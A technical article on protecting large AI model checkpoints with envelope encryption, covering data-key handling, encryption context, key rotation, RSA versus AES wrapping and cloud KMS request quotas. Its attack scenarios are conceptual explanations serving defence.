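# Envelope encryption and data-key caching for very large model checkpoints

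## Checkpoints, encryption keys and key services

Envelope encryption protects stored data with two layers of keys. A data key encrypts the data, and a root key, which never leaves the device or service that holds it, encrypts the data key. Organisations use this method for databases, disks and backups. It also suits AI model checkpoints, the saved copies from which a training run can resume. Checkpoints are unusual among encrypted files because they are so large and because thousands of processors may read the same one at once. Each machine needs the unencrypted data key before it can decrypt a checkpoint, so a restarting cluster can send a burst of requests to the service that holds the root key. Data-key caching reduces the burst by letting a machine keep the data key in memory instead of requesting it again, but it also means that more machines hold a usable key, and for longer.

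### What a checkpoint contains

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, often with the optimizer state needed to resume training. The optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts the weights after each batch of data. Optimizers in the widely used Adam family keep two running averages for every parameter, at four bytes each, while the weight usually takes two bytes in a 16-bit format. The optimizer state is therefore four times as large as the model. A checkpoint also holds some small items, such as the learning-rate schedule and training metrics.

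AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, gives the size as

$$\text{checkpoint size} = P \times (W + O)$$

where P is the number of parameters, W the bytes per weight (typically 2) and O the bytes of optimizer state per parameter (typically 8). For 100 billion parameters that makes 200 GB of weights plus 800 GB of optimizer state, or 1 TB in all. The ten bytes are a convention and not a law. Many training programs also save a 32-bit master copy of the weights, which adds four bytes per parameter and would bring the same checkpoint to 1.4 TB.

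A thief needs only the 200 GB of weights to run the model. The other 800 GB are useful mainly for continuing the same training run.

### The example cluster

AWS calculates its figures for an example cluster of 4,000 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips), with eight in each of its 500 nodes. The 100-billion-parameter model does not fit on one accelerator during training, so the software splits it across 32 accelerators in four nodes. One accelerator or one group of accelerators usually reads each piece, or shard, of the checkpoint. With an even split, each accelerator reads about 31 GB and each node reads 250 GB. The cluster holds 125 complete copies of the model (4,000 ÷ 32), which train at the same time on different portions of the data.

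Loading a checkpoint involves much more data than saving one. After each batch, the cluster combines the corrections that all 125 copies have computed and applies the same update to every copy, so they stay identical. The cluster therefore saves only one copy, writing 1 TB. When loading, every copy starts with empty memory and needs the full 1 TB checkpoint, so the copies need 125 TB in total.

That total assumes each copy keeps the whole optimizer state. Many large training runs instead spread it across the copies, so the cluster needs 125 sets of weights but only one set of optimizer state, roughly 26 TB. This affects key traffic less than one might expect, because all 500 nodes still have something to decrypt.

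The storage system would have to supply about 1,042 GB per second to deliver 125 TB in two minutes. AWS says loading usually takes 10 to 15 minutes when every node reads from storage itself, and recommends having leader nodes read the checkpoint once and pass it on over the cluster network.

Restarts are also frequent. AWS calculates that if each node has a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, a 500-node cluster has a failure every two days on average, before counting memory errors and network timeouts. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describe hardware failures in the newest AI data centers as daily and sometimes hourly. They also mention techniques that avoid a full reload after some failures by having the surviving nodes recompute only the part of a training step that was lost. Still, mass reads of the checkpoint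 are a routine part of training, and the key service has to handle them routinely.

### Keys, and where they live

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The usual algorithm is AES, and the usual key is 32 bytes of random data. Nobody can search through 2^256 possible keys, so an encrypted checkpoint is useless without its key, and keeping a 1 TB checkpoint secret only requires keeping those 32 bytes secret. Anyone who gets the key and any copy of the encrypted file can decrypt the model.

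Plain encryption hides data but does not reveal tampering. Authenticated encryption adds a short tag, 16 bytes in the common AES-GCM mode, which the encrypting program computes from the key and the encrypted data. The decrypting program computes the tag again and rejects the data if the two differ. Without a tag, an attacker who can write to the storage but has no key could flip bits in the weights, and the slightly damaged model may keep running without anyone noticing. If someone replaces a newer checkpoint with an old one, the old one will still pass this check unless the program also ties the tag to a name or version number.

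A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that generates and uses keys without releasing them in readable form. A program sends it a small piece of data and gets back the result of the key operation. A key management service (KMS) is a network service that checks permissions, performs operations with root keys and logs each request. Cloud providers generally run their KMSs on HSMs.

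The root key stays inside the HSM and encrypts only the data key, an operation called wrapping. The wrapped data key can be stored in ordinary storage beside the checkpoint until a node asks the KMS to unwrap it. The root key could in principle encrypt the checkpoint directly, but then every byte would have to pass through the HSM, which is built for small messages. On the example cluster, that would be up to 125 TB per restart.

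The HSM always protects the root key, but it protects the data key only until someone with permission requests it. After that, the data key is in a training node's memory, and its safety depends on that node.

### Who might steal weights, and what encryption at rest stops

The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and frontier AI companies for *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND argues that weights are what a thief would want, because training a model costs far more than running it. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. RAND cites irreversible leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a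 Mistral model in early 2024, and at least one of these, arguably both, was among the most capable models of its time.

RAND sorts possible attackers into five classes of increasing capability: amateurs; professional hackers who take whatever is easy; criminal syndicates and insiders; capable state-backed groups; and the few operations to which the most powerful states give top priority. It lists 38 ways to get at model weights, including stolen passwords, bribery and armed break-ins. The experts it consulted largely agreed that insiders are a serious risk. Guo and Tomlinson now count autonomous AI agents as insiders too.

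Encryption at rest, meaning encryption of data in storage, deals well with some of this. Without the key, nobody can read a stolen disk, a missing backup tape or a copied storage bucket. Such exposures do happen. RAND's examples of badly configured storage include the 38 terabytes of confidential data that Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed, as the press reported in 2023.

Encryption does not always protect data in a misconfigured bucket. Some storage services decrypt automatically for anyone their access rules admit, so a mistake in those rules exposes readable data. If readers also need permission to use the key in the KMS, that mistake alone does not expose readable data, because the key permission is configured separately.

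Encryption at rest does not protect a checkpoint from an attacker who controls a running machine. On a conventional server, the accelerators compute on decrypted weights, so the attacker can copy those weights from memory, along with the data key while it is there. RAND's examples include cold boot attacks, which recover encryption keys from memory chips after the power goes off. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if the operator does not properly clear an accelerator's memory, the next tenant may be able to read what remains. An attacker with stolen credentials that permit decryption can instead have the KMS unwrap the data key, and the KMS log will show a request that looks normal.

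Guidance is sometimes imprecise about when encryption protects data. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency announced joint guidance titled *AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the guidance recommends encrypting data at rest, in transit and during computation, and adds that encryption safeguards data even after an attacker has compromised the system that processes it. That can be true only of encryption during computation, which requires confidential computing, meaning hardware that processes data in an isolated area that the machine's operator and operating system cannot read.

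### Guidance on encrypting weights

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the NSA and six other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives the most direct official advice on keys. The agencies advise organisations to encrypt weights at rest and store the encryption keys in an HSM, so the weights can be decrypted on demand. They also recommend keeping an encrypted archive copy of every release, with the keys in a vault or HSM, so that no single location gives access to both the keys and the encrypted model.

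The instruction to "store the keys in an HSM" cannot be followed literally for the key that decrypts a 1 TB checkpoint, because that key has to leave the HSM and be used where the data is. For files of this size, the sensible reading is that the root key stays in the HSM and the data key is stored outside it in wrapped form. The agencies do not discuss this, or how long a machine may keep a key it has received. Their guidance is meant for organisations that deploy other people's models on their own premises or in private clouds, not laboratories that reload a training run on 500 nodes.

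RAND's report introduced the security levels, SL1 to SL5, that much of the later work uses. Each level describes a system that could probably withstand one of the five classes of attacker, and each includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Measures that bear on keys and encryption |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | At least 128-bit encryption of weights, in storage and over untrusted networks |
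| SL2 | Professional, opportunistic hackers | All keys in a key management system; weights only on servers; logs of sensitive interactions |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central, restricted weight storage; dedicated devices for weights and their security data |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
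| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; no way to recover a lost key |

On this scale, envelope encryption with a KMS is a basic measure. It belongs to SL2, a level at which RAND does not yet count insiders as part of the threat. The higher levels differ mainly in how they treat weights in use and the people and machines that can reach them. The SL5 rule on keys is also in tension with the purpose of a checkpoint. RAND wants no alternative route to a key at that level, so losing the key means losing every checkpoint that depends on it.

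RAND offers the levels as benchmarks, not as a compliance standard. Its experts agreed far more about SL1 and SL2 than about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. They overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step, though in mid-2024 RAND judged it not ready for production. A separate, undated list of controls from RAND adds hardware-based encryption at rest and regular backups of the weights in secure locations. The same data key may decrypt these backups as well as the original.

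*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) renames the levels weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5) to distinguish them from a new scale for research know-how. Encryption suits weights because they are a discrete digital object that an organisation can isolate, whereas know-how spreads through conversations and documents.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers the highest security level, SL5. It is a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026) from a non-profit task force that wants AI laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 expert staff, years of time and up to $1 billion. Machines with direct access to the weights sit in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections. They could not reach a public cloud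 KMS, so the organisation would have to run its key service inside. Data arrives encrypted, and only the accelerator decrypts it, using keys in a secure element that the host computer cannot read. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that commercial accelerators do not meet this requirement. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend on a protected environment in the server's main processor for memory isolation, and vendors leave physical attacks out of their threat models.

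The draft also sets a hardware cap on how fast data can leave an enclave. At a cap of, say, 100 kilobytes per second, 200 GB of weights would take about 23 days to get out, while a 32-byte data key would take less than a millisecond. The cap therefore protects the weights only while the attacker has no encrypted copy outside the enclave that a stolen key could decrypt. This is a strong argument for the 2024 advice to keep keys and encrypted models apart.

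NIST's own work is at an earlier stage. Guo and Tomlinson's draft came out in July 2026, and the comment period closed on 25 September. They name model theft as a major threat and recommend confidential computing for data in use, but they set no rules for the keys that protect weights, and they conclude that AI data center security lacks established standards. A parallel project, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, will adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI components, including model weights. By late October 2026 the project page offered a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, but not the overlay for developers, where rules on weight keys would most naturally go.

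## How envelope encryption works on a very large file

The big cloud providers encrypt a checkpoint in nearly the same steps, but they differ in who generates the data key and, depending on the settings, who holds it.

### Writing a checkpoint

Suppose a training host has 200 GB of weights in memory and must save them. The procedure in AWS's *GenerateDataKey*, the reference page for the API call that starts it, runs roughly like this:

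1. The host sends a GenerateDataKey request that names a root key and specifies a 256-bit data key. The KMS checks that the caller has permission.
2. The KMS generates 32 random bytes in an HSM, wraps a copy under the root key and returns both versions. The `Plaintext` field holds the readable key, and `CiphertextBlob` holds the wrapped one.
3. The host encrypts the weights with the readable key. The KMS takes no part in this and never receives the weights.
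4. The host erases the readable key from its memory.
5. The host uploads the encrypted weights (the ciphertext) and stores the wrapped key with them. The storage service has both but can decrypt neither.

In AWS's sample response, the wrapped copy of a 32-byte key is 167 bytes long, so it fits in a file header or the object's metadata. After step 4, it is the only copy left. According to AWS's *Generate data keys*, the KMS does not store, manage or track data keys. An operator who loses the wrapped key therefore cannot decrypt the checkpoint, even with the root key intact.

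In Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption*, by contrast, the host generates the data key and sends it to Cloud KMS for wrapping. Google's Tink library combines these steps and returns one ciphertext that includes the wrapped key, according to Google Cloud's *Client-side encryption with Tink and Cloud KMS*. The KMS briefly has the readable data key whichever side generates it, but the source of the randomness differs. Google's instructions suggest using the OpenSSL toolkit to generate the key from a password. A password is far easier to guess than 32 random bytes, so a checkpoint key should come from a proper random generator.

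Google Cloud also recommends generating a new data key for every write, which removes the need to rotate them. If a training run saves a checkpoint every hour, one leaked key then exposes only one checkpoint. This protection is limited, because a thief who gets one hourly checkpoint has a model almost identical to the next.

AWS offers a variant, GenerateDataKeyWithoutPlaintext, that returns only the wrapped copy. A job scheduler could use it to prepare keys for thousands of files without holding a plaintext key.

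### Reading it back

To load the weights, a host reverses the process:

1. The host fetches the ciphertext and the wrapped key from storage.
2. It sends the wrapped key, and nothing else from the checkpoint, to the KMS in a Decrypt request.
3. The KMS checks the caller's permission, unwraps the key in an HSM and returns the readable key.
4. The host decrypts the weights, checks the authentication tags and erases the key.

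The caller does not have to name the root key, because the KMS adds metadata identifying it to the wrapped copy. AWS's *Decrypt* describes this as a safeguard for people who have lost track of the key's name decades later, but still recommends naming the key every time. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves*, a review by the security firm Trail of Bits of how isolated environments use the KMS, gives a good reason to do so. The metadata has no cryptographic protection, so an attacker who can write to storage may be able to redirect the request to their own root key. The host would then load whatever weights the attacker had encrypted. If the request names the right root key, the KMS uses only that key and rejects anything wrapped under another.

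### Why the weights never go through the HSM

A KMS also has an Encrypt call, which encrypts a message directly under the root key, but its size limits are too small for a checkpoint. AWS accepts at most 4,096 bytes per call with a symmetric root key. Google Cloud's *Method* page for its encrypt call lists a limit of 64 KiB for software-protected and external keys, but only 8 KiB for the message and any associated data combined when the key is in an HSM. Google's guide to envelope encryption mentions only the 64 KiB limit.

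| Root key | Largest message | Calls for 200 GB | Calls for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS, symmetric | 4,096 bytes | 48,828,125 | 244,140,625 |
| Google Cloud KMS, in an HSM | 8 KiB | 24,414,063 | 122,070,313 |
| Google Cloud KMS, software or external | 64 KiB | 3,051,758 | 15,258,790 |

Reading would require far more calls than writing. If each of the 125 model copies in the example cluster decrypted its 1 TB directly with AWS KMS, one restart would take 30.5 billion Decrypt calls. At an illustrative rate of 100,000 calls a second, that would take three and a half days. With envelope encryption and one data key for the whole checkpoint, the same restart takes 500 calls, one per host.

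### Encrypting 200 GB on the host

Encryption on the host also has a size limit. AES-GCM encrypts data in 16-byte blocks and numbers them with a 32-bit counter, so one operation can encrypt at most 2^32 − 2 blocks, which AWS gives as 68.72 GB. The 200 GB of weights therefore need at least three operations and the full 1 TB checkpoint needs at least 15, but a single accelerator's 31 GB shard fits into one.

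Practical software uses much smaller pieces. The AWS Encryption SDK, a library for encrypting data on the client's machine, cuts the data into 4 KB frames and gives each frame its own tag. A 200 GB file becomes about 49 million frames, the same as the number of Encrypt calls in the table, but the host's own processor encrypts them. The tags alone add 781 MB, or 0.4%. They let a host check each frame as it arrives and start using it, whereas with one tag per 60 GB the host would have to hold all 60 GB before it could trust any of it.

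Each operation also needs an initialization vector (IV), usually a 96-bit number, which must never repeat under the same key. If it repeats, an attacker with both ciphertexts can cancel out the encryption to learn how the two plaintexts differ, and can start forging tags. The SDK uses the frame number as the IV. It allows 2^32 frames, or about 17.6 TB at the default frame size, which is more than enough for a checkpoint.

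Frame numbers are unsafe as IVs when machines encrypt with the same data key. The 32 accelerators that save the example checkpoint write their shards at the same time. If each one numbered its frames from 1 under the same key, frames with the same number in different shards would have the same key and IV. The SDK avoids this by deriving a separate encryption key for each file from the data key and a random 256-bit value. A laboratory that writes its own checkpoint code has to do something equivalent or request a data key for each shard.

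### How the KMS uses the root key

The KMS has the same problem with IVs on a different scale. It picks them at random, and the NIST rules for AES-GCM allow about 4.3 billion encryptions per key when IVs are random. A root key that wrapped 10,000 data keys a second would reach that limit in about five days.

AWS avoids the limit by never encrypting with the root key directly. For every call the HSM picks a random 128-bit number N and computes a one-time key from it:

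$$K_d = \text{HMAC-SHA256}(K,\ \text{counter} \,\|\, \text{constants} \,\|\, N)$$

Here K is the root key, the bars join the inputs end to end, and HMAC-SHA256 is a keyed hash function, whose output gives no practical way back to K. The derived key then wraps the data key P:

$$(C, T) = \text{AES-GCM}(K_d,\ IV,\ A,\ P)$$

C is the encrypted data key, T is the authentication tag, and A is associated data, which AES-GCM authenticates but does not encrypt. The caller receives a wrapped key containing the IV, N, C and T. When the wrapped key comes back in a Decrypt request, the KMS reads N, recomputes the derived key and checks the tag before it returns the decrypted data key.

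Strictly speaking, the root key doesn't wrap anything itself. This changes little for the operator, because anyone who can use K can recreate every derived key.

### Binding a wrapped key to one checkpoint

The associated data A lets a caller tie a wrapped key to a particular checkpoint. AWS calls what the caller puts there the encryption context, a set of non-secret labels such as `run=frontier` and `step=90000`. The caller supplies these labels when requesting the data key and must supply exactly the same ones, including case, when unwrapping it. The labels are optional, but AWS strongly recommends them.

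Suppose a laboratory protects two training runs, "frontier" and "demo", with the same root key. A loading service fetches checkpoints for users and has permission to unwrap keys for both runs. A contractor has access only to the demo folder, but finds a way to copy the frontier ciphertext and its wrapped key into that folder. The contractor then tells the service to load the "demo" checkpoint. Without an encryption context, the KMS unwraps the key and the contractor gets the frontier model.

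With a context, the service builds the labels from the folder it is reading and sends `run=demo`. The key was wrapped with `run=frontier`, so the tag does not match and the KMS returns an InvalidCiphertextException instead of a key. Google Cloud's *Additional authenticated data* describes the same attack with private diaries instead of models. Security engineers call this a confused deputy attack, in which an attacker who lacks a permission tricks a program that has it.

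Trail of Bits points out that the labels protect nothing if the attacker can choose them. If the service read them from a small file next to the checkpoint, the contractor would copy that file too. Keeping the labels secret doesn't help either, because AWS logs the context in plaintext. A policy on the root key gives firmer protection. AWS's *Encryption context* shows how to allow Decrypt only when the request carries a particular label, so a role restricted to `run=demo` cannot unwrap the frontier key even with the correct frontier labels.

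An investigator can use the logs to see which checkpoint each request concerned. Google Cloud does not log its equivalent.

Both companies suggest using the file path, or part of it, as the bound text. A renamed or moved file then fails to decrypt, which is probably a nuisance for checkpoints because operators routinely move old ones to cheaper storage or another region. Labels for the run and step can be used instead, since they stay the same when a file moves. They also prevent an attacker from passing off an old checkpoint as the latest, provided the loading program gets the expected step number from somewhere the attacker cannot edit.

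The context covers the wrapped key, not the encrypted weights. If all 32 shards share one data key, somebody can swap two shards in storage and the KMS cannot detect it. The host has to include the shard number in the associated data when it encrypts each shard.

The context also does not stop an attacker who has permission to call GenerateDataKey, because they can request a fresh key with the correct labels, encrypt altered weights and replace both files. Trail of Bits advises that, after the initial setup, no one outside the isolated environment should keep this permission. This is hard to arrange on a training cluster, because the hosts save checkpoints all the time and need the permission to do so. A compromised training host can therefore substitute an altered checkpoint as well as steal one.

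### Encrypting on the training host or in the storage service

The procedures above use client-side encryption, in which the training host holds the data key. With server-side encryption, the host sends readable data over a protected connection and the storage service encrypts it. According to AWS, Amazon's storage service S3 requests the data key, encrypts the object, stores the wrapped key as metadata and discards the readable one. When someone downloads the object, S3 has the KMS unwrap the key and returns the decrypted data.

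| Party | Client-side encryption | Server-side encryption with a KMS |
|---|---|---|
| Training host | Readable data key and weights | Readable weights only |
| Storage service | Ciphertext and wrapped key | Readable data key and weights, during each transfer |
| KMS | Data key, during the call | Data key, during the call |
| Thief with a copied disk | Ciphertext and wrapped key | Ciphertext and wrapped key |

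Server-side encryption needs no changes to the training code and keeps data keys out of host memory. However, the operator has to trust the storage service with the weights, and any caller with the right permissions receives them already decrypted, on whatever machine the caller uses.

Those permissions depend on the encryption setting. Since January 2023, S3 has encrypted every new object by default with keys it manages, and downloading such an object requires only permission to read the bucket. If the operator selects a KMS key instead, the person downloading also needs Decrypt permission on that key.

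Programs normally upload files this large in several parts. With server-side encryption, AWS requires Decrypt permission as well as GenerateDataKey for these uploads, so a host that only saves checkpoints must also have permission to unwrap their keys. With client-side encryption, that host needs only GenerateDataKey, and a separate set of hosts can have permission to read the checkpoints.

S3 also automatically uses the object's full name as the encryption context. If the operator turns on a shared bucket-level key to reduce KMS requests, the context is only the bucket's name, so it no longer distinguishes one checkpoint from another.

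### What rotating the root key changes

A root key has a name and key material, the secret bytes used to wrap and unwrap data keys. Rotation replaces the material but keeps the name. If an operator turns on automatic rotation, AWS KMS generates new material once a year unless the operator sets another interval. It wraps new data keys with the new material and keeps all the old material to unwrap earlier ones.

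Suppose a checkpoint is saved in March and the KMS key is rotated in June. When a host sends the March wrapped key to the KMS in July, the KMS selects the March key material and returns the same data key as before. The encrypted weights are also unchanged. AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys* states that rotation does not rotate data keys, re-encrypt data or do anything about a compromised data key. Trail of Bits adds that rotating a compromised root key leaves the data keys under it decryptable.

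AWS advises against rotation unless a regulation or contract requires it, arguing that keeping the old key material cancels any security benefit. Google Cloud recommends rotating regularly and after any suspected incident. AWS is right about the most likely attack, credential theft, because stolen credentials work on old and new material alike. But rotation would help in the unlikely case that an attacker extracted the March material from an HSM, because they still couldn't decrypt any checkpoint saved after June.

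An operator can move a wrapped data key to a different root key with one small request, AWS's ReEncrypt call, but this doesn't change the data key itself. Replacing the data key takes much more work, because a host has to decrypt the whole checkpoint, encrypt it again under a new key and write it back. For the example checkpoint, that means reading 1 TB and writing 1 TB. AWS confirms that S3 objects need this full rewrite even to change the root key.

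According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption*, Cloud Storage works similarly, using the new version of a rotated key only for new objects, whereas Google's Spanner database re-encrypts its data keys under the new version. Even after a full rewrite, the old data key still decrypts any ciphertext that a thief copied earlier.

### AES or RSA for the wrapping

So far both layers have used AES. RSA is a public-key method, so anyone with the public key can encrypt, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. The advantage for checkpoints is that a host could generate a data key and wrap it with the public key without a KMS request or KMS permission. The private key could stay in the KMS and be used to unwrap the data key when somebody loads the file.

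A 32-byte data key fits within the RSA size limit, which on AWS is 190 bytes for a 2,048-bit key with the SHA-256 variant of the usual padding. But RSA wrapping lacks several of the protections above. It has no encryption context, so nothing ties the wrapped key to a checkpoint. The wrapped copy carries no metadata, so the operator has to record which root key and algorithm belong to it. AWS KMS does not rotate RSA keys automatically, and GenerateDataKey does not accept them, so the operator has to build the procedure from other calls.

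The larger objection to wrapping data keys with RSA is how long the wrapped keys stay in storage. A sufficiently large quantum computer could recover an RSA private key from its public key. A thief could copy the wrapped keys and encrypted checkpoints today, wait for such a computer, and then decrypt every copied checkpoint whose data key was wrapped under that RSA key. AES-256 is much less exposed, because the best known quantum attack roughly halves its effective key length to 128 bits, which is still far too long to search.

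NIST plans to phase out RSA. Its final report on the subject, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), sets out the move from quantum-vulnerable signatures and key-establishment schemes to quantum-resistant ones. The report deprecates RSA at all approved key sizes after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026), and NIST will disallow quantum-vulnerable methods altogether after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). Federal agencies have an earlier target, 2030, for key establishment.

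Those dates began to look late in early December 2026, when the NSA warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the first reactions, which disagree about RSA. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the other common public-key method. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the advisory that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or badly weakened, but that RSA might serve as a stopgap. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials see no immediate threat.

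On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to them. This advice concerns public-key cryptography, and AES wrapping already meets it.

There is little reason to risk wrapping keys with RSA, since AES is the default and costs nothing extra, and nobody outside a small circle knows how soon RSA will be broken. This holds even though a checkpoint from 2026 may be worth little by 2035, at least to a competitor. An operator who already has RSA-wrapped keys can rewrap them under AES without touching the weights, but this does not help with copies someone has already taken.

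Even when AES protects the stored key, other parts of the path still use public-key cryptography. The readable data key travels from the KMS to the host over a TLS connection, which relies on public-key methods to set up its own keys. For isolated environments, AWS can add a second layer by encrypting the data key to a public key that the environment supplies, but it accepts only RSA for this. According to AWS, operators who create a root key elsewhere and import it can also use RSA to protect it in transit. The import case deserves the most attention because an eavesdropper who recorded the import and later broke both the connection and the RSA layer would have the root key, and with it every data key wrapped under that key.

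### What "the root key never leaves the HSM" guarantees

AWS says that root keys never leave its validated HSMs unencrypted, but encrypted copies do leave, for instance when AWS replicates a key to another region. Google Cloud says that key material never leaves the boundary of the Cloud KMS system. This is a weaker promise for its software-protected keys, which are not kept in an HSM. Only Google's HSM option keeps the decrypted material away from the servers that answer requests.

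For an HSM-backed key, the promise means that nobody can take the root key out of the HSM and unwrap data keys unobserved. It does not cover a data key that a host has already received.

Suppose a host calls Decrypt at 09:00 and receives the data key for 200 GB of weights. At 09:01 an intruder on that host, who already has the encrypted file from a badly configured bucket, copies the 32-byte key from memory. At 09:05 an administrator notices something odd and disables the root key, so the KMS rejects new Decrypt requests. A week later the intruder decrypts the weights on another computer using the copied key. This requires neither a KMS request nor the root key, which has stayed in the HSM as AWS promised. The log therefore shows only the legitimate call at 09:00.

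Keeping the root key inside the KMS did limit the damage to other checkpoints. While the intruder controlled the host, they could use its credentials to unwrap any data key that the policy allowed, but each attempt went through the KMS, which logged it, and the attempts stopped working at 09:05. If the intruder had stolen a copy of the root key, they could have unwrapped every data key under it offline, including those for checkpoints the host had no permission to read.

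## How cloud key services limit requests

Cloud providers limit how many KMS operations, such as unwrapping a data key, an account or project may request in a given time. Once a customer exceeds this request quota, the KMS may reject requests it would otherwise accept, which is called throttling.

Quotas limit the number of calls, so unwrapping the key to a 1 TB checkpoint uses as much quota as unwrapping the key to a 1 KB file. Decrypting a checkpoint under a single data key takes one call per host, regardless of its size, but decrypting a folder of a million tiny files with a key each takes a million calls.

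### AWS

AWS sets a separate quota for each account in each region and starts a new count every second. For symmetric root keys, AWS's *Request quotas* lists a default of 100,000 operations a second in Northern Virginia, Oregon and Ireland, 20,000 in Ohio, Singapore, Sydney, Tokyo, Frankfurt and London, and 10,000 everywhere else, although AWS's general reference also lists Spain at 20,000. Moving a training job from Oregon to Stockholm therefore cuts the default quota by nine-tenths, though AWS will consider requests for more.

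Eight operations share this quota, including Decrypt, Encrypt and GenerateDataKey, so saving and loading checkpoints both count against it. In a region with a quota of 10,000, a customer can make 7,000 GenerateDataKey calls and 2,000 Decrypt calls in the same second, but not 9,500 GenerateDataKey calls and 1,000 Encrypt calls. RSA root keys have a separate quota of 1,000 operations a second in every region.

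Administrative calls have separate and much smaller quotas. DisableKey, which an administrator might need urgently after a break-in, is limited to five calls a second. At that rate, a laboratory with 1,000 root keys would need more than three minutes to disable them all.

Some sources give older, lower values for these quotas, so a system designed to those values will stay within the current limits. AWS (2018) raised the limit from 1,200 to 10,000 in its three largest regions and to 5,500 elsewhere. In July 2024, AWS (2024) announced that it had doubled the defaults, from 50,000 to 100,000 in those three regions. An example about file downloads in *Request quotas* still uses 5,500, 10,000 and 50,000, but the table there has the current values.

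The quota is far lower for a custom key store, which keeps root keys outside the standard KMS hardware, either in the customer's own AWS CloudHSM cluster or in a key manager outside AWS. Each store can handle 1,800 operations a second, and every call also counts towards the account's ordinary quota. A laboratory in Oregon that uses a custom store for more control over its root key therefore has a request rate 98% below the default. AWS does not raise the limit for CloudHSM stores, and its documentation is inconsistent on whether it will for external ones. An account can have ten stores, but a host has to send a wrapped key to the store that holds its root key, so extra stores do not help when every host needs the same key unwrapped.

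AWS warns that it may throttle a CloudHSM store below the 1,800 limit if the HSM cluster is busy with other commands. The customer can relieve a busy cluster by adding HSMs, but this does not raise the limit. In AWS's tests on an older model, going from two HSMs to six raised the rate of RSA signatures from 2,000 to 5,000 a second.

With an external store, the customer's equipment has to answer within 250 milliseconds. The *AWS XKS Performance Summary* reports tests by Thales, a security company, of key managers it sells for this purpose. One set-up met the time limit only up to about 500 operations a second, while another handled 843 a second with 20 simulated users. The ceiling therefore depends heavily on the equipment, and an operator should measure it before relying on the 1,800.

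### Google Cloud

Google Cloud changed its system on 16 February 2026. It now counts tokens instead of requests, and an operation that needs more processing costs more tokens. According to Google Cloud's *Quotas*, encrypting or decrypting with a symmetric key costs 100 tokens. A project can by default use 6 million tokens a minute with software-protected keys, so the average rate is

$$\frac{6{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens per minute}}{100 \text{ tokens per operation} \times 60 \text{ seconds}} = 1{,}000 \text{ operations per second}$$

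Google allows 3 million tokens a minute, or 500 operations a second, for keys in its HSMs. It allows 10,000 tokens a second, or 100 operations a second, for external keys, which stay in a key manager outside Google.

Under this system, decrypting with a 2,048-bit RSA key in an HSM uses 1,500 tokens. A 4,096-bit key uses 14,000, which is 140 times as many as an AES operation. The default HSM allowance covers 30,000 AES unwraps a minute but only 214 with RSA-4096.

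The counting period matters as much as the rate. Before the change, Google enforced its HSM quota of 500 symmetric operations every second, so a burst of 5,000 requests in one second was ten times the limit. Google now counts by the minute, and the same burst uses a sixth of the minute's quota. The average rate hasn't changed, but the new rule suits training clusters much better because they make almost no key requests for hours and then many at once. Google still counts requests for external keys by the second.

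Google also distinguishes soft from hard enforcement. Under soft enforcement, a project that has used up its quota can keep making requests as long as the KMS has spare capacity. Under hard enforcement, Google refuses requests over the quota even if the system could serve them. Soft enforcement applies to encryption and decryption with software and HSM keys. Hard enforcement applies to every request that uses an external key, and to creating or importing an HSM key, which a training job rarely does.

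Under soft enforcement, a cluster may run well above 500 operations a second for months without an error. Operators can't count on this spare capacity, though, because it depends on what Google's other customers are doing at that moment. Even if every test restart succeeded, Google could reject some requests during a restart on a busy day.

The defaults apply to new projects. Google calculated starting limits for older projects from each project's previous limits and usage. It recommends an automatic adjuster that follows typical usage, and advises owners of busy new projects to increase traffic gradually over one or two weeks or request a higher quota in advance. Requesting quota in advance is probably better for a training cluster, because its typical usage is a poor predictor of its peak.

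Looking up a key's details counts as a read, and the default quota for reads is only 600 a minute. If the loading program on every host checks the key's status before requesting a decryption, those checks will exceed their quota long before the decryptions exceed theirs. The read quota is also softly enforced, except for external keys.

### Azure

Microsoft Azure offers two key services. Key Vault is a shared service with quotas. Managed HSM gives one customer a dedicated group of HSMs and has no quota on cryptographic operations, so the speed of the hardware sets the limit.

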